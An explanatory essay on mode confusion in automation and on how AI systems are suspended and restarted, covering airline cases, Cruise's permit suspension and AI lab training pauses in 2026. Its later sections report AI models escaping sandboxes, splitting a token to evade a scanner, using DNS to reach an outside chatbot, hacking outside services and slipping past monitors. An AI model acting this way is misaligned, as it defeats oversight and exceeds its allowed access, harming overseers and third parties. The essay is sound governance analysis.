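| Ambiguous interface | "Release" sends one payment in Advisory but lifts every hold in Limited | The effect of the button |
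| Inconsistent behaviour | Three errors demote the agent on every day except the last of the month | The trigger that applies today |
| Indirect mode change | The daily check demotes the agent after the clerks have gone home | Any sign that a trigger occurred |
| Limit on the operator's authority | The software ignores stop orders while it writes the bank file | The authorizing party, which for that minute is nobody |
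| Unintended side effect | Correcting a supplier's address also removes the payment ceiling | The second effect of the edit |
| Missing feedback | The agent drops to Advisory but the screen still shows Limited | The new state, and so the fact that somebody must now release payments |

A good transition table does not prevent all of these changes. The invoice agent's table gives the trigger, parties and effect of the automatic demotion, but the demotion is still an indirect mode change because no clerk does anything to cause it. The company wouldn't want to abolish it, since waiting for a person to notice the errors would be slower, but it has to tell the clerks when the demotion happens.

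Rodriguez and colleagues show how a designer can miss such a change. Their example is a partly invented flight computer, based on a pilot's guide to the MD-11 airliner. Suppose the speed limit is 250 knots below 10,000 feet. If the aircraft is flying faster than 250 knots as it descends through 10,750 feet, the computer changes mode by itself and levels the aircraft off at 10,000 feet. It resumes the descent when the speed has dropped to 247 knots. One screen shows the pilot the message "speed limit exceeded", but the display that names the current mode doesn't change, so he has to work out why the aircraft has stopped descending.

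Their remedy is to add "stop descent" and "begin descent" alerts. The computer would still change mode without an order, but the pilot would be more likely to notice. They also found that the pilot's guide and the computer's specification disagreed about what starts an early descent, so even a pilot who had memorized the guide would be wrong about the trigger.

### The climb that did not stop

A side effect is harder to spot when each step looks sensible. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses a case from a NASA simulator study that included the MD-88 airliner.

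The aircraft was level at 2,100 feet when the crew received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the chosen height. He then selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that climbs at a fixed airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot changed mode by itself to begin levelling off, which disarmed altitude capture.

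A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a wheel to set a climb of about 4,000 feet a minute. This put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb, and with capture disarmed, the autopilot would not end it. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed its assigned height. He stopped the climb by hand at about 5,500 feet. Capture had armed and then disarmed, and the only warning was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from one window of the display.

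Rushby describes the autopilot and the pilot's understanding of it as separate state machines. The autopilot has a pitch mode, which controls how the aircraft climbs (at a fixed vertical speed, at a fixed airspeed, levelling off, or holding its altitude), and a record of whether capture is armed. The pilot has a simpler model. Once he arms capture, he expects it to stay armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or he cancels it. This is reasonable, because a pilot shouldn't need to know how the autopilot carries out the last few hundred feet.

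The two models agree as long as this condition holds:

pilot expects capture ⇔ (capture is armed OR the autopilot is levelling off)

A model checker, the kind of program that tries every sequence of events, took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks it.

| Event | Pilot's model | Autopilot | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No capture | Vertical speed; not armed | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Capture | Vertical speed; armed | Yes |
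| Aircraft nears the chosen height | Capture | Levelling off; not armed | Yes, since the aircraft will stop |
| Pilot selects a vertical speed | Capture | Vertical speed; not armed | No |

Leveson and Everett Palmer, who reported the original incident, had already examined it by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft holds its new height. When Rushby made that change, the program found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed "altitude hold" halfway up would disarm capture without knowing it. Rushby altered the design so that "altitude hold" only suspends capture, and the program found a third mismatch. Pressing the arming button a second time during the levelling-off cancelled the arming, but the aircraft levelled off anyway. He made the autopilot ignore that button while levelling off. The program then checked all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

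The final repair leaves the pilot unable, for a few seconds, to cancel capture with the button that normally cancels it. This limit on the operator's authority is another flaw on Leveson's list. Rushby says the best solution isn't obvious.

He also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed. If a light shows the true value and the pilot looks at it before every action, the two models agree after each action. In the simulator, though, the captain had a tenth of a second between the automatic change and his own adjustment, so only a change to the logic would have helped him, not a light or more training in reading the display.

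Rushby doesn't know whether his model matches a real MD-88, and he uses the method to look for faults, not to prove that there are none. The method also depends on guessing what pilots believe. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, report that it is still hard to get an accurate mental model from an operator. They describe a proposal to start with questionnaires and refine the answers into the smallest safe model, which a company could then teach. For the invoice agent, the company could begin by asking the clerks what they think makes the agent stop paying.

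### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco, killing three of the 307 people on board. The official NTSB report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), describes a mode change that worked as designed but that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode, expecting it to speed the descent. But the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, then went into HOLD mode, which leaves the levers where the pilot put them.

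Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the case, explains that on older aircraft, a pilot who wanted to adjust the engines for a moment had to disconnect the autothrottle first. HOLD removes the need for this step because the autothrottle senses the pilot's hand on the levers and gives up control. In effect, this hands speed control from the machine to the pilots, but these pilots never accepted it because they didn't know it had happened.

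They also missed a way out of HOLD. Each pilot has a flight director, a display that shows where to steer. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors makes the autothrottle control speed again. According to the NTSB's presentation of its findings, some crews had an informal practice of turning both off and then turning one back on. On this approach the pilot flying called for "flight director off", but the two were never off at the same moment, so the autothrottle did not resume controlling speed. Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the effect on the autothrottle.

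At about 500 feet, the aircraft passed through the correct descent path, sinking at 1,200 feet a minute with the engines still at idle. At that rate it was 25 seconds from the ground. Nobody made the callout due at that height. The pilot monitoring said "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft was flying at 110 knots instead of 137, and added power too late to climb away.

### The crew or the mode logic

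The NTSB gave four crew errors as the probable cause of the accident. The crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, failed to monitor the airspeed, and delayed abandoning the landing. The board said that the automation's complexity, and its poor description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, contributed to the accident. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said that the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

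There is a good case for treating the crew's failure to monitor airspeed as the main cause. The airspeed indicator was working, so any of the three pilots could have seen the speed falling without knowing anything about HOLD. Airlines had flown the 777 since 1995 without a fatal crash, which suggests that ordinary monitoring usually catches the problem.

Asiana admitted that its pilots had failed to watch their speed. But GBH's *NTSB* (2014) reports that the airline argued they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so even after HOLD. The 777 has a function that reactivates the autothrottle when the speed falls too low, but it doesn't work in HOLD.

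Asiana's argument can't excuse a crew that went so long without looking at the airspeed, but it is stronger as an argument about preventing the next accident. People watch a quantity less closely when a machine normally controls it, so their monitoring is weakest where the design depends on it. An autothrottle that always overrode the pilot would defeat the purpose of HOLD, but one that stepped in only near a dangerous speed would not. The NTSB recommended better training on the 777's autothrottle and asked Boeing to develop a change that would keep its large aircraft from losing too much speed or height in any phase of flight.

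### How often pilots are surprised

Asiana 214 is one accident, so it can't show how common unnoticed mode changes are. When the psychologist Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots for NASA in the 1980s, about 55% said the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the aircraft. A follow-up with Boeing 737 pilots at another airline gave similar results. But some of those surprises may have been harmless, and pilots would not have reported mode changes they never discovered.

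The NASA simulator study behind the MD-88 case gives more direct evidence. Twenty-two airline crews each flew a realistic two-hour mission, and aircraft strayed from their assigned altitude five times, or about once every nine hours of flying. If each deviation involved a different crew, 23% of crews were affected, but with so few crews the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 45%. The deviations may also have had different causes, and counting them leaves out mode errors that did not affect altitude. Both sets of figures come from cockpits designed decades ago. They show that careless pilots are not the only ones who lose track of modes, but they can't be used to estimate a rate for a modern aircraft, let alone a software agent.

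### Permissions that outlive their grounds

In March, the finance director tells the invoice agent to pay a haulage company without review for two weeks, because the clerk who handles transport is on holiday. The agent stores the instruction in its memory as "pay the haulier without review", omitting the two-week limit. In September it is still paying the haulier without review, although the reason for the exception has gone. A log of transitions shows nothing wrong, because the agent has been in Limited since March.

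*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that keep information from one task to the next. An agent that forgets everything after each task is comparatively easy to check, because it is behaving properly if its instructions are sound and it has permission for the tools it is using. Once stored information can authorize an action, checking the present task isn't enough. A saved login can give access long after the user meant it to end, and a summary written months ago can outweigh newer evidence because the software retrieves it more readily.

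They propose examining every stored item on six points. The haulier note shows what each would require.

| Point | Question to ask of the note |
|---|---|
| Authority | What entitles this note to influence a payment? |
| Scope | Which supplier and which dates does it cover? |
| Mutability | Can anyone revise it, or does it expire? |
| Provenance | Who gave the instruction, and when? |
| Recoverability | Can the company find and correct the payments that relied on it? |
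| Actionability | Is it a fact, a preference or a standing order? |

When the agent stored a shortened version of the director's instruction, it left out the two-week limit. This made a temporary exception permanent, although no one had revoked or extended anything.

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that they focus more on how agents accumulate and retrieve information than on how anyone governs, repairs or deletes it. They say the collection does not cover the whole field, so the imbalance is more reliable than any exact proportion. They also point out that nothing inherently prevents current agents from using a tool under an expired permission, or a deleted record from surviving in a copy.

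An expiry date is the simplest protection, and the software can enforce it without information about why the permission exists. But it ends the permission only on a set date, and the reason for the permission can disappear the day after somebody renews it, for example because a supplier has changed hands or the agent itself has changed.

### Deriving authority afresh

Suppose the finance director promoted the invoice agent in March after reading a review of its drafts. In June the supplier replaces the agent's language model with a new version. The agent keeps the same name, login and state, but the review describes the work of a model that the company no longer uses.

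In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (ACCA), Shajari (2026) proposes that an agent should not automatically keep its authority after a change of this kind. ACCA covers learning as well as deliberate modification, since an agent that rewrites its own instructions or stores new skills may behave differently without anyone installing anything.

In ACCA, the person or organization that delegates authority sets a ceiling. What the agent may do at any moment, its effective authority, depends on the evidence that currently supports it and can never exceed the ceiling. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it passes two tests:

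Valid(e, t) AND Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Xₜ is the present condition of the agent and its surroundings. In June, the March review is still valid, because it is genuine and nobody has withdrawn it, but it is no longer applicable, because it concerns a different model. The claim that the agent drafts payments reliably then loses its support, and under a suitable policy the agent falls back to Advisory until somebody reviews the new model's drafts.

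This can happen even if the agent itself doesn't change. Shajari's example is a trading agent tested in calm markets. If prices start to swing violently, the tests no longer apply, and the agent's authority might shrink from trading by itself to making recommendations. For the invoice agent, the equivalent could be a sudden surge of invoices in a currency the review didn't cover.

ACCA, like Zhu and Wang's design, increases a version number, the authority epoch, each time effective authority changes, and approvals issued under an earlier number stop working. In ACCA, new evidence alone can raise the number. If that evidence reduces the trading agent's limit while an approved order waits in a queue, the software that guards the exchange rejects the order, even though nobody has edited a rule or revoked a permission. A system that reacted only to such actions would let the order through.

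Shajari also deals with changes that add some powers and remove others, which simple rules about "more" and "less" authority overlook. State A is no more permissive than state B if B allows every request that A allows. In these changes, the old and new states each allow some requests that the other doesn't. For example, the invoice agent's ceiling might drop from €1,000 to €500 while it gains permission to pay new suppliers. A company that lets software reduce authority freely but requires a signature for any increase should require one for this change too.

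The strongest reason for this approach is that it ties each permission to the facts that justified it. A fixed rule that any modification cancels all authority would be safer in theory, but an agent that stores a few new notes every day would never leave Advisory. ACCA tries to re-examine only what a change affects, using a map of which claims depend on which facts. If nobody recorded that the review depended on the model version, replacing the model would not trigger a re-examination, and the old authority would continue.

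ACCA can also restore authority when the evidence recovers. The invoice agent, for example, could return to Limited without anyone ordering it that day, because the director had approved a ceiling months earlier. Shajari's design allows a policy to require human approval, and the company should use that option for a payment agent.

ACCA would also produce the kind of change that confuses operators, because every automatic reduction or recovery of authority is an indirect mode change, perhaps triggered by a fact that no clerk has heard of. If a company adopted it without a clear display, the agent's permissions would match the evidence, but clerks wouldn't know what the agent was currently allowed to do.

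The evidence so far is thin. Shajari tested the design only in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The software reduced and restored authority and blocked outdated orders as intended. The tests did not show how often the map would miss real changes, or how much useful work an agent would lose to needless reviews. Shajari does not claim that the design prevents harmful behaviour in general.

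### Announcing a change

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules for designing displays. The rule on modes is that a display should always show the current mode, what the system does and aims for in that mode, and what would make the system leave it. It should also give clear notice when the mode changes. For the invoice agent, a line at the top of the clerks' screen could read "Limited: pays invoices up to €1,000. Two errors today; a third returns it to Advisory." A clerk who had seen that line would be less surprised to find 100 drafts waiting the next morning.

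Another rule is that people must be able to take full control, because a notice is of little use to someone who can't act on it. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Designers still have to find the changes that need announcing. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts an existing hazard analysis method for this purpose. Analysts use it to look for places where a wrong belief about the automation would lead an operator to do something harmful. The method suits systems where several people and programs share control, because a table of one machine's modes would leave out much of the confusion.

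The case for these rules comes mostly from accidents and from reasoning about how people pay attention. Jalaeian and colleagues drew on 120 articles for their list and revised it after 21 practitioners had used it to assess real designs. Those trials tested whether designers could apply the rules but did not measure whether operators missed fewer mode changes as a result, and the paper calls for such tests. Rushby's light kept the two models in agreement after each of the pilot's actions, but only for a hypothetical pilot who always looked at it.

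Louder announcements are not always better, because notices compete for people's attention. If the invoice agent announced each of its 100 daily payments and a clerk spent 20 seconds on each notice, reading them would take 33 minutes a day. With an error rate of 1%, the three-error rule demotes the agent about once in 13 days, so the clerk would have to spot one demotion notice among nearly 1,300 payment notices. Jalaeian and colleagues also warn that a forceful but misleading interruption can make people perform substantially worse, so they recommend the least assertive signal that works.

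Their scale of assertiveness runs from showing nothing to taking over from the user. The table applies its middle part to the invoice agent.

| Strength | What the clerk sees | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The state's name and limits, always in the same place | The current state |
| Highlight | The name changes colour for the rest of the day | A promotion that the director announced last week |
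| Interruption | A notice that the clerk must acknowledge before continuing | An automatic demotion to Advisory |
| Hard stop | No payment can leave until somebody meets a condition | Resuming after an unexplained suspension |

Interrupting the clerk with a required click is worth the annoyance when the system is demoted, because from then on no invoice gets paid unless a person releases it. The same reasoning applies to the autothrottle on flight 214, which displayed "HOLD" when watching the speed became the pilots' task alone.

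## Suspending and restarting AI systems

A regulator can suspend a whole fleet of driverless cars, and an AI company can stop training one of its own models. These decisions need the same details as the suspension of a single agent, plus a clear condition for restarting, because a developer loses money while its system is idle and will push to restart it.

California's permits for driverless cars are a useful comparison because the state's rules and the order it issued against Cruise are both public.

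### The suspension of Cruise

*Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), prohibits operating a vehicle in autonomous mode on the state's public roads except as the state's rules permit. The DMV issues the permits. On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits with immediate effect, 22 days after one of the company's taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. One permit covered Cruise's public service, and the other covered tests with nobody at the wheel.

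*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) gives two legal grounds for suspending each of Cruise's permits. For the public service permit, the department found that the cars were not safe for the public's operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. For the driverless testing permit, it found that an act or omission by the company had created an unreasonable risk and that road safety required an immediate suspension.

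Bernard Soriano, a deputy director of the California DMV, signed the order to stop driverless testing (California DMV, 2023). The collision had happened under the other permit, so the order had to justify stopping testing as well. The stated reason was that the test cars might also be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved.

The second reason was what Cruise had told the department. At a meeting on 3 October, the department saw a video that ended when the car first stopped. It later learned from another agency that the car had then moved again, and it received the full video on 13 October. A law firm's investigation, which Cruise later published, found that employees had meant to play the full video without explaining what it showed, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly.

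The department took another 11 days to act after it received the full video, and Cruise's cars could still carry passengers during that time. Even when a regulator has the power to suspend operations immediately, how soon it does so depends on how quickly it gets the evidence and decides what it means.

Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. If it ran driverless test cars anyway, the police could impound them. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not pause the suspension.

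The public condition for restarting was vague. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, and the suspension had no set length. The department sent Cruise the steps for reinstatement but left them out of its statement, so outsiders could not judge how close Cruise was to returning. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

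The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxis, as a passenger service. San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the commission's jurisdiction as overlapping with the DMV's. On the day of the suspension, the city repeated its request that the commission reverse its unlimited expansion of the service. A company that satisfies one agency may therefore still need to satisfy the other.

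### California's rules since April 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, but they leave the commission's separate requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a service. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

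California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out two procedures for restricting, suspending or revoking a permit. Without suspending a permit, the department can reduce the number of cars, their operating area or their hours, or require a person on board.

| | Order with notice | Immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of grounds | Company ignores a request for information; unreasonable risk of injury | Company misrepresents safety information; imminent hazard |
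| Takes effect | After 30 days' written notice | At once |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days |
| Hearing | Before the order takes effect; if there is no decision by then, the department must postpone the order | Within 21 days of the request; the order stays in force |

The new procedure gives a company in Cruise's position a hearing by a fixed date. The department's two main complaints against Cruise, the danger and the missing information, would still fall under the immediate procedure.

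However, three grounds appear under both procedures, so the same trigger in the table can have two outcomes. For example, if federal regulators order a trucking company out of service, the department may suspend its permit at once or give it 30 days' notice. Some flexibility is reasonable because one out-of-service order may be more urgent than another, but the rules include no guidance on how the department should choose.

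The restart condition has a similar weakness. An affected company must keep its cars off the road until the department has verified that the company "has described how the deficiencies" have been addressed, and a convincing letter could meet that requirement without a real repair. The department must then lift the order once it is satisfied that the deficiencies have been addressed, which should require a real repair. This duty protects the company from a regulator that keeps adding demands, but the rules set no deadline for the department's decision.

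A permit to offer a service does not expire, but certain changes require a new approval, such as a new area, different hours, or a top speed more than 15 mph above the one on the permit. The increase is measured from the speed on the permit, so a company can't avoid the requirement by raising the speed in small steps. The list does not include a new version of the driving software. That omission would be hard to defend under Shajari's approach, in which evidence about a system loses its force when the system changes.

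Other officials have faster, narrower powers. A local emergency official can send a company an electronic message closing an area, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass it to the department within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks it urgent. The officer can't suspend the permit but can supply the evidence for a suspension.

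### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

No American agency issues permits for training AI models, so the company training a model usually decides when to stop. OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in 2026. Some pauses affected *reinforcement learning* (RL), a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards good results. Others affected *inference*, which means running a trained model.

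The table combines OpenAI's announcements with press reports about them. "Not published" means the detail does not appear in these sources, although OpenAI may have a record of it.

| Pause | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | Condition for restarting | Restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal long-horizon model, reported 20 July | Model evaded restrictions during internal use | Not published | Internal access to the model | Not published beforehand | Limited access, several weeks before the report |
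| Two-week RL pause, announced 18 August | Hugging Face attack; signs that the Astra model might have critical cyber abilities | Not published | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring; pass mark not published | After two weeks; exact dates not published |
| Largest planned RL run | Same as above | Not published | That run | More evidence of alignment and tests of the safeguards; pass mark not published | 28 August |
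| September pause | Agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | Not published | All other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further security tests | 1 October |

OpenAI published a lot about its triggers and less about its restart conditions. It is the responsible party in every row, but the announcements do not identify who ordered any of the pauses or approved any of the restarts.

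Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations. On 31 August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused for several weeks its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. These measures were closer to a California restriction than to a full suspension, since they stopped the riskiest activities and let others continue.

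### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model in the July report, which could work on one problem for hours or days, behaved during limited internal use. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but its benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After searching for about an hour, the model found a flaw in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub.

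In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a code that works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step could look harmless to a filter that checked one action at a time.

OpenAI withdrew access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. To test it, the company replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more unwanted actions than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or the share of unwanted actions that the monitor caught.

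One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI seems to have judged the missed actions by their actual effects, but a decision to restore access should also consider the harm they could have caused.

The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may authorize a restart if the alarm was false. This keeps false alarms from wasting much time, but the user wants the result and so may be inclined to dismiss a real alarm as false. A second reviewer for the more serious alarms would help.

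### Two triggers in August

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each workload separately, restarting some under new controls and keeping others paused until staff had changed them. This resembles a transition table in which each workload has its own condition for restarting, and it let low-risk research resume without waiting for the rest.

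The second development concerned Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that on 7 August the company concluded it could not rule out Astra having reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the Hugging Face attack and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. It describes the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause had ended by 18 August, it must have started by 4 August, three days before the Astra finding. In that case, the finding can't have triggered the pause, though early test results may already have worried the staff. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)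 later linked the pause to the Hugging Face attack alone. A log with the date and trigger of each pause would have shown what prompted this one.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI had already said it would eventually release Astra, so only the timing and safeguards were undecided. The delay is therefore a weaker test of a company's willingness to stop than a decision that might end the project.

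OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it published results from a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack, in which its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of trials and Astra never did. These results are only indirect evidence about the future versions of Astra that the restarted run was meant to produce, because more RL can change how a model behaves. OpenAI would need to repeat the tests during the run, and its new monitoring requirements for training partly serve that purpose.

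### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was looking for information about a person who had written a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent discovered that the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, still connected to the live internet. The agent used DNS to send messages to an outside chatbot. After the chatbot answered a test question by saying that Paris is the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions.

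OpenAI had published a rule for such cases a month earlier. When monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity.

In September the run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier. Staff expected it to stop automatically and, when it didn't, were unsure whether it should have. The published rule gives the duty to three teams without specifying which of them must act or what to do when an automatic stop fails. Making one person on each shift responsible for stopping the run by hand if the software has not done so would resolve both problems.

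OpenAI permanently abandoned the affected run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Before the paused work could restart, it required staff to confirm that the gap was closed and to carry out further *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These conditions were more specific than any it had announced for the August pauses.

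Press coverage gave a different impression of the trigger. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. The agents had found developer keys at the Department of Education and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI promises in the story to resume only when it is "confident" that it has additional safeguards, a condition that nobody outside the company could check.

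OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, when it resumed RL training and internal inference, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company says the pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start on 20 September, but the Associated Press dates the decision to pause to 25 September, only six days before training resumed. OpenAI may have started counting when it stopped the first run. It published its full account of the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, more than three weeks after training resumed.

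OpenAI carried out the promised tests by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting. It did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. A route that is difficult to exploit could still exist, which matters because the model that triggered the pause had been persistent.

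Outside checks of OpenAI's repairs are incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of these to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the repairs. In California, by contrast, the department that suspends a permit must itself be satisfied before the cars return.

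### Who may halt a model under the companies' policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on severe risks from its models. In the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The policy gives no decision-making power to anyone who doesn't work for or direct the company.

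The framework does contain a fixed trigger. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. In Astra's case, much depended on when OpenAI declared the threshold crossed. On 7 August, OpenAI believed that Astra might be Critical. It paused much of the work on the model but let some training continue under stricter security. On 1 September, four days after the largest run had restarted under the new requirements, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. When the trigger formally applied, OpenAI had already written the safeguards that would allow it to continue.

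This order of events makes sense because the company acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof. But the framework would be clearer if it listed "we cannot rule it out" as a trigger and stated the effect. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Earlier versions of the policy assigned the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

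That change makes the condition for pausing depend partly on other companies. If three developers are about equally advanced, all lack adequate safeguards, and each will pause only if it has a significant lead, none of them will pause, although each might prefer that all three did. OpenAI's framework has a milder provision of this kind, which lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

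The new policy doesn't prevent Anthropic from pausing, and the company did stop some of its work in the summer. But a good decision made at the time doesn't give outsiders the same information as a kept promise, which lets them predict what the company will do next time and criticize it if it does something else.

### What governments can order

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

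A provider can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Such a decision could serve as a published condition for restarting a system. But the Commission's powers concern models on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches that market. The Commission could take Astra off the market, but it would struggle to stop a training run like the one in September, when no customer was using the model.

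In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it doesn't let an official order a pause. An auditor could gain the power to attest that a company had met its own condition for restarting a system, but only if the company had written one down.

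California can't suspend OpenAI the way it suspended Cruise, because training a model doesn't require a permit. The state's law on advanced models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI has asked California to add a requirement to monitor models during training and evaluation.

The state instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, Blycha and colleagues report. The suit alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. A court will have to test these allegations. Even if the state wins, a lawsuit is a slow way to stop a system, whereas the DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars with a letter that took effect the same day.

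### Fixed triggers or discretion

Fixed public triggers would let outsiders check whether a company had kept its promises. OpenAI currently promises to slow or stop work whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. Because OpenAI makes that finding itself, it breaks the promise only if it continues after judging the risk unacceptable.

Rules written in advance also reduce the influence of money on the decision to resume. OpenAI reports that its new security standards have caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring takes up about 20% of the computing power used for the inference it covers. A company bearing such costs has a reason to decide that resuming is safe. If the conditions for resuming are written down, staff who want to wait can cite any that have not been met.

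Fixed triggers also help people act quickly. The reviewers in September lost time because they were unsure whether the run should have stopped. With a rule in place, the person watching knows they can stop the run without further permission, although the rule can't repair a faulty automatic stop.

The best argument for discretion over when to suspend a system is that new systems fail in new ways. OpenAI concluded from its experience with a long-horizon model that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". A list of specific triggers would probably not have covered the agent that talked to a chatbot through the DNS, but a manager with the power to stop anything worrying could respond to it.

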